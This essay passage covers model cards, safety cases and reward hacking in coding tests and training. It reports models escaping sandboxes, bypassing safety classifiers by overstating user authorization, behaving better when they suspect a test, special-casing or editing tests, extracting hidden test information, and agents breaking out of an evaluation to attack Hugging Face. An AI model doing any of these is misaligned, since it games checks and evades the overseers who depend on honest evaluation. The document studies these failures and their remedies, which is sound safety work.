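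The card covers reward hacking in two sections, one on cheating and lying in reinforcement learning environments and one on cases where the model mentions its grader. Anthropic also monitored the model's work inside the company. In rare cases, the model got around safety classifiers or malfunctioning permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, not counting any that the monitoring missed. The card also describes Mythos 5.1 as one of the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing side tasks unnoticed. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

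Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself, but outside groups provided some checks. METR, a group that evaluates advanced models, ran tests whose results agreed with Anthropic's view that the risk from automated AI research remains low. Another outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed test environment, to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

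### When the model recognizes a test

Two months later, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. But the new models also more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did, which Anthropic says makes their behavior in real use harder to predict. The lower rate could reflect better behavior, better recognition of tests, or both.

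To tell these apart, a reader needs to know how much the suspicion changes the model's behavior. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the card offers little or no estimate of this. The card does report that in 43% of audit transcripts, an examination of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a specific choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Neither number shows whether the choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been.

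peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried a simple experiment on this question. The test environment tempts the model to take a forbidden shortcut. When the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and it covers one artificial environment. If the pattern holds more widely, a low cheating rate from a test that the model recognizes would describe how it behaves when it expects a check, and could say little about ordinary use.

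The card's disclosures gave outsiders a specific gap to investigate. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly disputes Anthropic's treatment of one of its autonomy thresholds. A table of scores alone would not have given either critic much to examine.

### What developers leave out

Ordinary model cards are much less thorough. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analyzed 32,111 of them on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found that their quality varied widely. Developers filled in the training section most consistently and often left out limitations and evaluation. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards from the same site and found that more than 90% covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, but only about 60% mentioned uses the model was not intended for.

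The large developers have become less open by one measure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies on 100 items, and their average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some items changed between editions, so the two averages aren't strictly comparable. The lowest scorers, xAI and Midjourney, got 14 points each, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. The other 11 companies averaged about 45 in 2025, still below the 2024 average.

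Most companies disclosed evaluations of capabilities and risks, but they disclosed less about their methods, whether outsiders could reproduce the results, and overlap between training and test data. Readers need these details to detect gaming.

Even open models may not come with full documentation of their training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full account of the data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Outsiders can download and test these models, but without seeing the data they have to infer from the answers whether a model was trained on the test questions, as Zhang and colleagues did using new arithmetic problems.

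There is little evidence that documentation changes what readers do. *What's documented in AI?* reports adding detailed cards to 42 models that had lacked them, and finding a moderate association with more downloads. This suggests that people notice cards, but it doesn't show that they chose more suitable models. A well-written card could attract downloads for a bad model. A better experiment would give people a task and several models, show cards to half of them, and record how often each group picked a model whose score was unsuitable for the task.

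### Ticking the boxes

Documentation can become a target like any other measure. A developer can fill in all nine sections of a model card with generic warnings and learn nothing. In the transparency index, the five companies scored from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, ranked in the middle. The index's team suspects that large companies try to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to be highly transparent. Since every item counts for one point, a company can also collect the easy points and withhold awkward information.

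*"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) reports another concern, that cards serve practitioners and regulators better than the people a model affects. For example, a parent whose family gets a high risk score from a county's model is unlikely to look for its model card.

Standard formats are one way to make omissions easier to notice, because an unanswered question leaves a blank row. They also let readers compare two developers' answers to the same question. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* found a large gap between the original proposal for model cards and the cards developers were writing. It introduces a tool that prompts data scientists to complete the missing parts while they work, and a lab study found that the tool improved the quality of documentation. A format can require an answer, but someone still has to check whether it is true.

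In an outside audit, Gray Swan, an AI security company, tested leading models for reward hacking in 25 scenarios. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that Gray Swan says it funds its own public assessments and keeps editorial control. Gray Swan also developed 12 new safety tests with Nvidia, whose models it rates. This is a potential conflict of interest, though Nvidia's models did badly.

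Auditors use proxies too, and their results can differ. Gray Swan found a reward-hacking rate of 4.1% for both Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. On the unfinished benchmark that peralice helped develop, the rates were about 10% and 30% respectively. The two sets of scenarios may elicit reward hacking in different ways, so neither gives a model's overall rate. An audit is most useful when its documentation makes this clear to readers.

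Public pressure has had some effect. During the 2024 round of the transparency index, companies disclosed information on an average of 16.6 items they had not previously made public. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) records that seven of the 13 companies submitted reports for the 2025 edition and the index's team wrote the other six. Stanford HAI concludes that transparency still depends mostly on each company's priorities, not on industry-wide incentives.

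Laws may give companies a stronger incentive to disclose, because withholding information is riskier when disclosure is a legal duty. OpenAI (2026) published a framework in May explaining how its safety practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice, and Anthropic has a similar one. But a legal duty could also encourage companies to write for the regulator and disclose only the minimum.

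### Safety cases

A system card can report that a model misbehaves in 0.01% of completions without arguing that this is acceptable. Alignment researchers have proposed asking developers for that argument in the form of a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries such as nuclear power have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents them as one way for developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

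Suppose a company plans to run an agent on ten million tasks a month. Tests suggest that the agent exceeds its permissions in 0.01% of tasks, and that a monitor catches 99% of those cases. The agent would then exceed its permissions 1,000 times a month and escape notice ten times. A model card could list the two percentages and stop. A safety case would have to defend several further claims:

- The tests resemble the real tasks closely enough for 0.01% to apply, even if the agent can recognize a test.
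- The monitor catches 99% of the violations that could do serious harm, not just 99% of an easy sample.
- The company has considered the other ways in which the agent could cause serious harm.
- Ten undetected violations a month are tolerable, given what the agent has access to.

If a model like Fable 5.2 cheated 7% of the time when it expected a test and 34% otherwise, a safety case that relied on the lower figure would fail unless the company could show that the agent would cheat as rarely in use. A model card, by contrast, could accurately report the 7% rate without pointing out this problem.

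Some of Anthropic's documents come close to this. Its Risk Reports cover all of its current models and explain how their capabilities, the ways they could cause harm, and the company's protections fit together. Each system card then explains how the new model changes that assessment. In the September card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned behavior would cause catastrophic harm from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes an earlier commitment by Anthropic to develop an "affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels.

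A safety case can be persuasive but wrong, because the company that wants to release the model usually writes it. The company may also apply a favorable test result to conditions the test didn't cover. But an outside reviewer can challenge a safety case one claim at a time, such as by checking whether a monitor catches 99% of serious violations as claimed. A reviewer with only a system card must first guess what argument the company would make from the scores.

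## Coding tests as both benchmark and training reward

The coding scores in a system card usually come from automatic tests. Each test runs a program on some input and checks the result, and a program counts as correct if it passes all its tests. Developers also use this rule as a reward when they train models to write code. Machine learning and AI alignment therefore use the same proxy for coding, which makes their remedies easier to compare.

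Tests cover only some inputs, while the goal is a program that does what the user asked on every input. Tests may look safer than a reward model because long answers and flattery don't raise the score, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* points out that such checks reward the outcome regardless of how the model reached it.

### Tests that reject correct programs

SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of a problem and the project's code from before the developers fixed it. Its fix must pass tests that the old code failed, without breaking anything that worked before. The model can't see the tests. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems, three engineers to each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

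Many faulty tests survived this review. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of the code that the description didn't specify. For example, one set of tests looks for a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working fix with a different function name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described, as in one problem whose description covers a single bug but whose tests cover three.

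About 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark, are flawed. If nobody could pass them without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be about 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. The audit concentrated on problems that a model often failed, so it was better suited to finding tests that are too strict than too lenient.

Some models had prior knowledge of the tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't ask for, and in its written reasoning the model recalled the parameter from the software's later release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. Flawed tests increase the advantage a model gets from this contamination,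 because they accept the original fix but may reject an equally good alternative.

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, where the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It later audited that benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Investigator agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and panels of five engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

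Some of these tests let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers identified this as the most common fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agent review found it in 4.1%. Most of the other faults make correct programs fail. If no model could pass the tasks with those other faults, the highest possible score would be about 75% by the engineers' labels and 77% by the agents'. The actual top score was higher, so models must have passed some of these tasks. They may have guessed or remembered the missing requirements, or the reviewers may have wrongly called some tasks broken.

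Tests that reject correct programs are a case of construct invalidity, and lenient tests also give an optimizer something to exploit.

### Programs written for the tests

The simplest exploit is special-casing, in which a program recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected answers. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows a model doing this on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The model could see two tests for a function that takes a list of numbers. Its program returned 6 for the first test's list, 14 for the second's and 0 for every other list.

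Khalifa and colleagues showed models up to three tests per problem and hid the rest. An honest program with a bug can pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones, so they had a language model judge whether each program was exploiting the visible tests. Its judgments agreed moderately to substantially with human labels. After one 7-billion-parameter coding model was trained on a different task with a different exploit, the share of programs that cheated, among those that passed the visible tests, rose from 4% to 41%. The model had apparently learned a more general tendency to game tests.

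### Edits to the tests themselves

The training task was an arithmetic puzzle in which the model had to combine several numbers to reach a target, using each number once. The model received one file with the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and a second file with the test. It returned both files, so it could change either one. The proxy reward was 1 if the test passed. The true reward, which the researchers did not use in ordinary training, was 1 if the answer solved the original puzzle. They counted an answer as a hack if its proxy reward was 1 and its true reward was 0.

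In one puzzle, the goal is to make 57 from the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10, which can be done with 83 − 96/6 − 10. One trained model instead replaced the test with a version that accepts any answer. Another changed the target to 175, which it could reach.

Only two of eight models learned to hack when they went straight into reinforcement learning. The researchers then gave the other six initial training on 15,599 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed its test, as is common practice, including the roughly 1.2% that cheated. Qwen2.5-7B then learned to hack during reinforcement learning and ended up doing so on 96% of puzzles, while Llama-3.1-8B still didn't hack. Selecting examples by whether they passed the test had introduced the exploit, and reinforcement learning on the same proxy then made it more common.

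Editing a test is a clear case of causal Goodhart, because it can raise the score without improving the program. How readily a model does this depends partly on how often its honest attempts succeed. Wu and Tang (2026) found this in *From Rebound to Remedy* when they let two small models overwrite the tests for LeetCode programming problems. The models first rewrote the tests badly, keeping checks that their own programs failed. They then went back to honest attempts but solved few of the medium and hard problems. After about 25 training steps, they returned to the tests and replaced the checks with print statements that always pass. On easier problems, one of the two models kept writing honest solutions. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct answers could count in each update, both models turned to hacking sooner.

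### Agents that study the scorer

Cheating can also make a model's capabilities hard to measure. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard setup. In one task it used its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

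| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

None of these treatments gives the model's true ability. Suppose it makes ten attempts, of which four are honest successes, two are honest failures and four are cheats. Counting the cheats as failures gives a success rate of 40%, but assumes that the model couldn't have solved those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives 80%, but assumes that it could have solved all of them. Discarding them gives 67%, but in METR's tests this left too little data, because the cheating affected several of the long tasks that are most informative. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the tasks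 as taking people from a few minutes to a day, so an estimate of 270 hours is far outside the range that METR tested.

METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied on the general trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, though METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result.

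A more serious case followed in July, when OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face. Investigators spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they concluded that the agents' main motive was to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. Keeping a scorer secret can therefore fail to protect it if agents are able to reach it.

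### Remedies compared on the same puzzle

Khalifa and colleagues tested several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B, the model that had ended up hacking 96% of puzzles. The remedies included removing the cheating examples before the initial training, reducing the reward for detected hacks during reinforcement learning, and using prompts that forbade tampering.

Inoculation prompting takes the opposite approach by adding a line to the training prompt that tells the model about the loophole and how to use it. Developers remove the line after training, hoping the model will have learned to cheat only when the prompt invites it to. In the experiment, the model hacked nearly every puzzle with the line in place and almost none without it.

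| Remedy | Hacking rate | Puzzles truly solved | What developers need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove cheating examples first | Near zero | About 78%, the best result | The true result for each example, once |
| Penalize detected hacks | Below 20% | Recovered and kept rising | A hack detector throughout training |
| Inoculation prompting | Below 20% | Fell early, then partly recovered | Knowledge of the loophole |
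| Mild prompt against tampering | Below 20% | About 40% | Knowledge of what to forbid |
| Strict prompt against tampering | Below 20% | Zero | Knowledge of what to forbid |

The model trained with the strict prompt solved nothing, but the prompt would look like a success if judged by hacking rate alone. Inoculation may have hurt performance because a model that cheats throughout training gets little practice at solving puzzles.

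Filtering gave the best result, and developers only have to check the examples once. But it removes only the exploits that models learn from the examples. Two of the original eight models discovered hacking during reinforcement learning without having seen any cheating examples, so filtering could not have helped with those.

The penalty reduces the reward for hacking but doesn't eliminate it. If the penalty is p, a hack earns 1 − p, an honest solution earns 1 and a failure earns 0. A model that solves a puzzle with probability s earns s on average by trying honestly, so hacking earns more reward when s is below 1 − p. That threshold is 75% when p = 0.25 and 25% when p = 0.75. Larger penalties worked better in the experiment and also reduced special-casing on HumanEval, where the cheating rate fell from 38% to 15%.

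### When the detector makes mistakes

The penalty in this experiment detected every hack because it used the true reward to identify them. Khalifa and colleagues argue that developers could detect these hacks without the true reward by comparing the files before and after the model's attempt. Every hack in the puzzle changes the test, the numbers or the target, so the comparison would find it. But it would miss special-casing, which changes only the file that the model is supposed to write.

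If a detector misses 20% of hacks at random and p = 0.75, the average hack earns 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.40 instead of 0.25, so hacking is worthwhile on more puzzles. The problem is worse if the detector always misses one kind of hack, because that kind still earns the full reward and training will favor it.

Wu and Tang tested two imperfect detectors on the LeetCode problems. The first was Claude Haiku 4.5, which judged whether each answer seemed to exploit the test. The second used the model's internal activations. The researchers wrote pairs of sentences, one about taking a shortcut and one about doing the work properly, such as closing a support ticket without fixing the problem and fixing it first. They averaged the difference in activations between the two kinds of sentence to get a "shortcut" direction, then scored each answer by how far its activations pointed that way. With no penalty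 in place, a randomly chosen hack scored higher than a randomly chosen honest answer about 97% of the time.

Their more successful formula changes the reward r of an answer with an above-average score to

r × (1 − α × σ(z)).

Here z is how many standard deviations the score is above the average for answers to the same problem, and σ is a function that rises from 0.5 at z = 0 toward 1. With α = 1, an answer at z = 1 keeps 27% of its reward. With α = 2, every above-average answer loses its whole reward, and most end up with a negative reward. Increasing α from 1 to 2 cut one model's hacking rate from 84.0% to 24.9%.

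The formula also takes the reward away from honest answers that happen to score above average. This did little harm when the tests were locked and could not be hacked. Under those conditions, one model solved 15.0% of problems with the penalty and 15.2% without it.

The table shows the results for both models. Wu and Tang measured hacking with editable tests and problem-solving with locked ones, so a model couldn't raise its problem-solving score by editing the tests.

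| Training | Phi-4-mini: hacked / solved | Llama-3.2-3B: hacked / solved |
|---|---|---|
| Editable tests, no remedy | 99.9% / 1.2% | 78.9% / 1.9% |
| Penalty from the AI judge | 31.6% / 8.1% | 23.6% / 4.3% |
| Penalty from the shortcut score | 24.9% / 12.0% | 15.1% / 5.1% |
| Locked tests, no penalty | 2.5% / 15.2% | 1.9% / 6.8% |

On Qwen3-4B, a newer model, the shortcut penalty reduced hacking from 79.0% to 18.1% and raised the share of problems solved from 11.5% to 20.1%. Both detectors are useful, but locking the tests during training worked much better for the two models in the table. Wu and Tang acknowledge that restricting permissions is generally simpler than their method, and they gave the models access only to study hacking. Such a penalty is more useful against exploits that no permission setting can block.

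As with other monitors, training against an internal detector can teach a model to evade it. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) therefore adjust the model's activations while it runs instead of changing its training. One version does this only when the activations point too far in the hacking direction, and removes only the excess.

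The method was tested on Qwen3.5-27B with programming problems whose tests are deliberately wrong, so that a model can pass only by cheating. Without any remedy, the model hacked 27% of these problems and solved 75% of the corresponding normal ones. With the best adjustment, which changed the activations at every step of the reasoning, it hacked 0% and solved 82%. The more selective version limited the hacking rate to 3% or less.

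A written list of principles against reward hacking did almost as well, with a rate of 2%. The puzzle model was trained with the prompts that ruined it, whereas this model was larger and had already finished training. Meek and colleagues expect written instructions to become less reliable over very long tasks. Their results cover one model and one main set of coding problems, and the AI judge's labels for their training examples did not always match people's judgments.

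### What the usual remedies would have caught

**Repaired and hidden tests.** Repairing the SWE-bench tests would stop them from rejecting good programs. It would do less about memorized fixes, which would also pass the repaired tests. Hiding tests is the usual defense for benchmarks, but its protection can be limited. SWE-bench's tests were hidden from the models, but models had seen some of the fixes in training. Wu and Tang's models overwrote tests that never appeared in their prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about hidden tests during the evaluation. Developers also need to prevent models from accessing or changing the tests, and Wu and Tang's locked condition is the only direct measurement here of how much that helps in training.

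**More tests.** None of these experiments measured the effect of adding tests, so it has to be inferred. A faulty program that fails on 10% of inputs passes three random tests about 73% of the time and 30 random tests about 4%. Extra hidden tests should also expose a program that returns 0 for every list it doesn't recognize. They would not help if the model can overwrite the test file, and tests of features that nobody asked for would make the benchmark worse.

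Wu and Tang's training runs all included a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001, and the models still learned to hack. They didn't try a stronger penalty, but it would probably work poorly here. A hack and a correct program earn the same reward, so the best policy under the penalty raises the probability of both by the same factor.

Suppose the base policy never solves a certain puzzle but hacks it 1.2% of the time, and that passing earns a reward of 1. Keeping the hacking rate below 5% would require a penalty weight of at least about 0.68. But the same penalty would also keep a correct solution below 5% if it started at 1.2%, because the penalty limits all learning, including the kind developers want.

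**Human review.** In 2024, three engineers reviewed each problem in SWE-bench Verified but missed many of the flaws. The later audit used more engineers and began with problems that a strong model kept failing, so the engineers knew where to look. Reviewers would easily notice a test that approves everything, but not a memorized fix, because it looks like good work.

Reading every answer during training is usually impractical. Wu and Tang's runs each generated 256 answers per step for 200 steps, or 51,200 programs. A small sample can still reveal an exploit. Cheating appeared in 1.2% of the puzzle examples, so someone who read 200 of them at random would have had about a 91% chance of seeing at least one case. One case would have been enough to justify checking the rest automatically before training began.

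Review becomes less useful if models learn to cheat in ways that people don't recognize. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehavior was overt enough for OpenAI to detect and report. METR would worry more about a future model that seemed to misbehave much less, because that model might only have learned to avoid detection.
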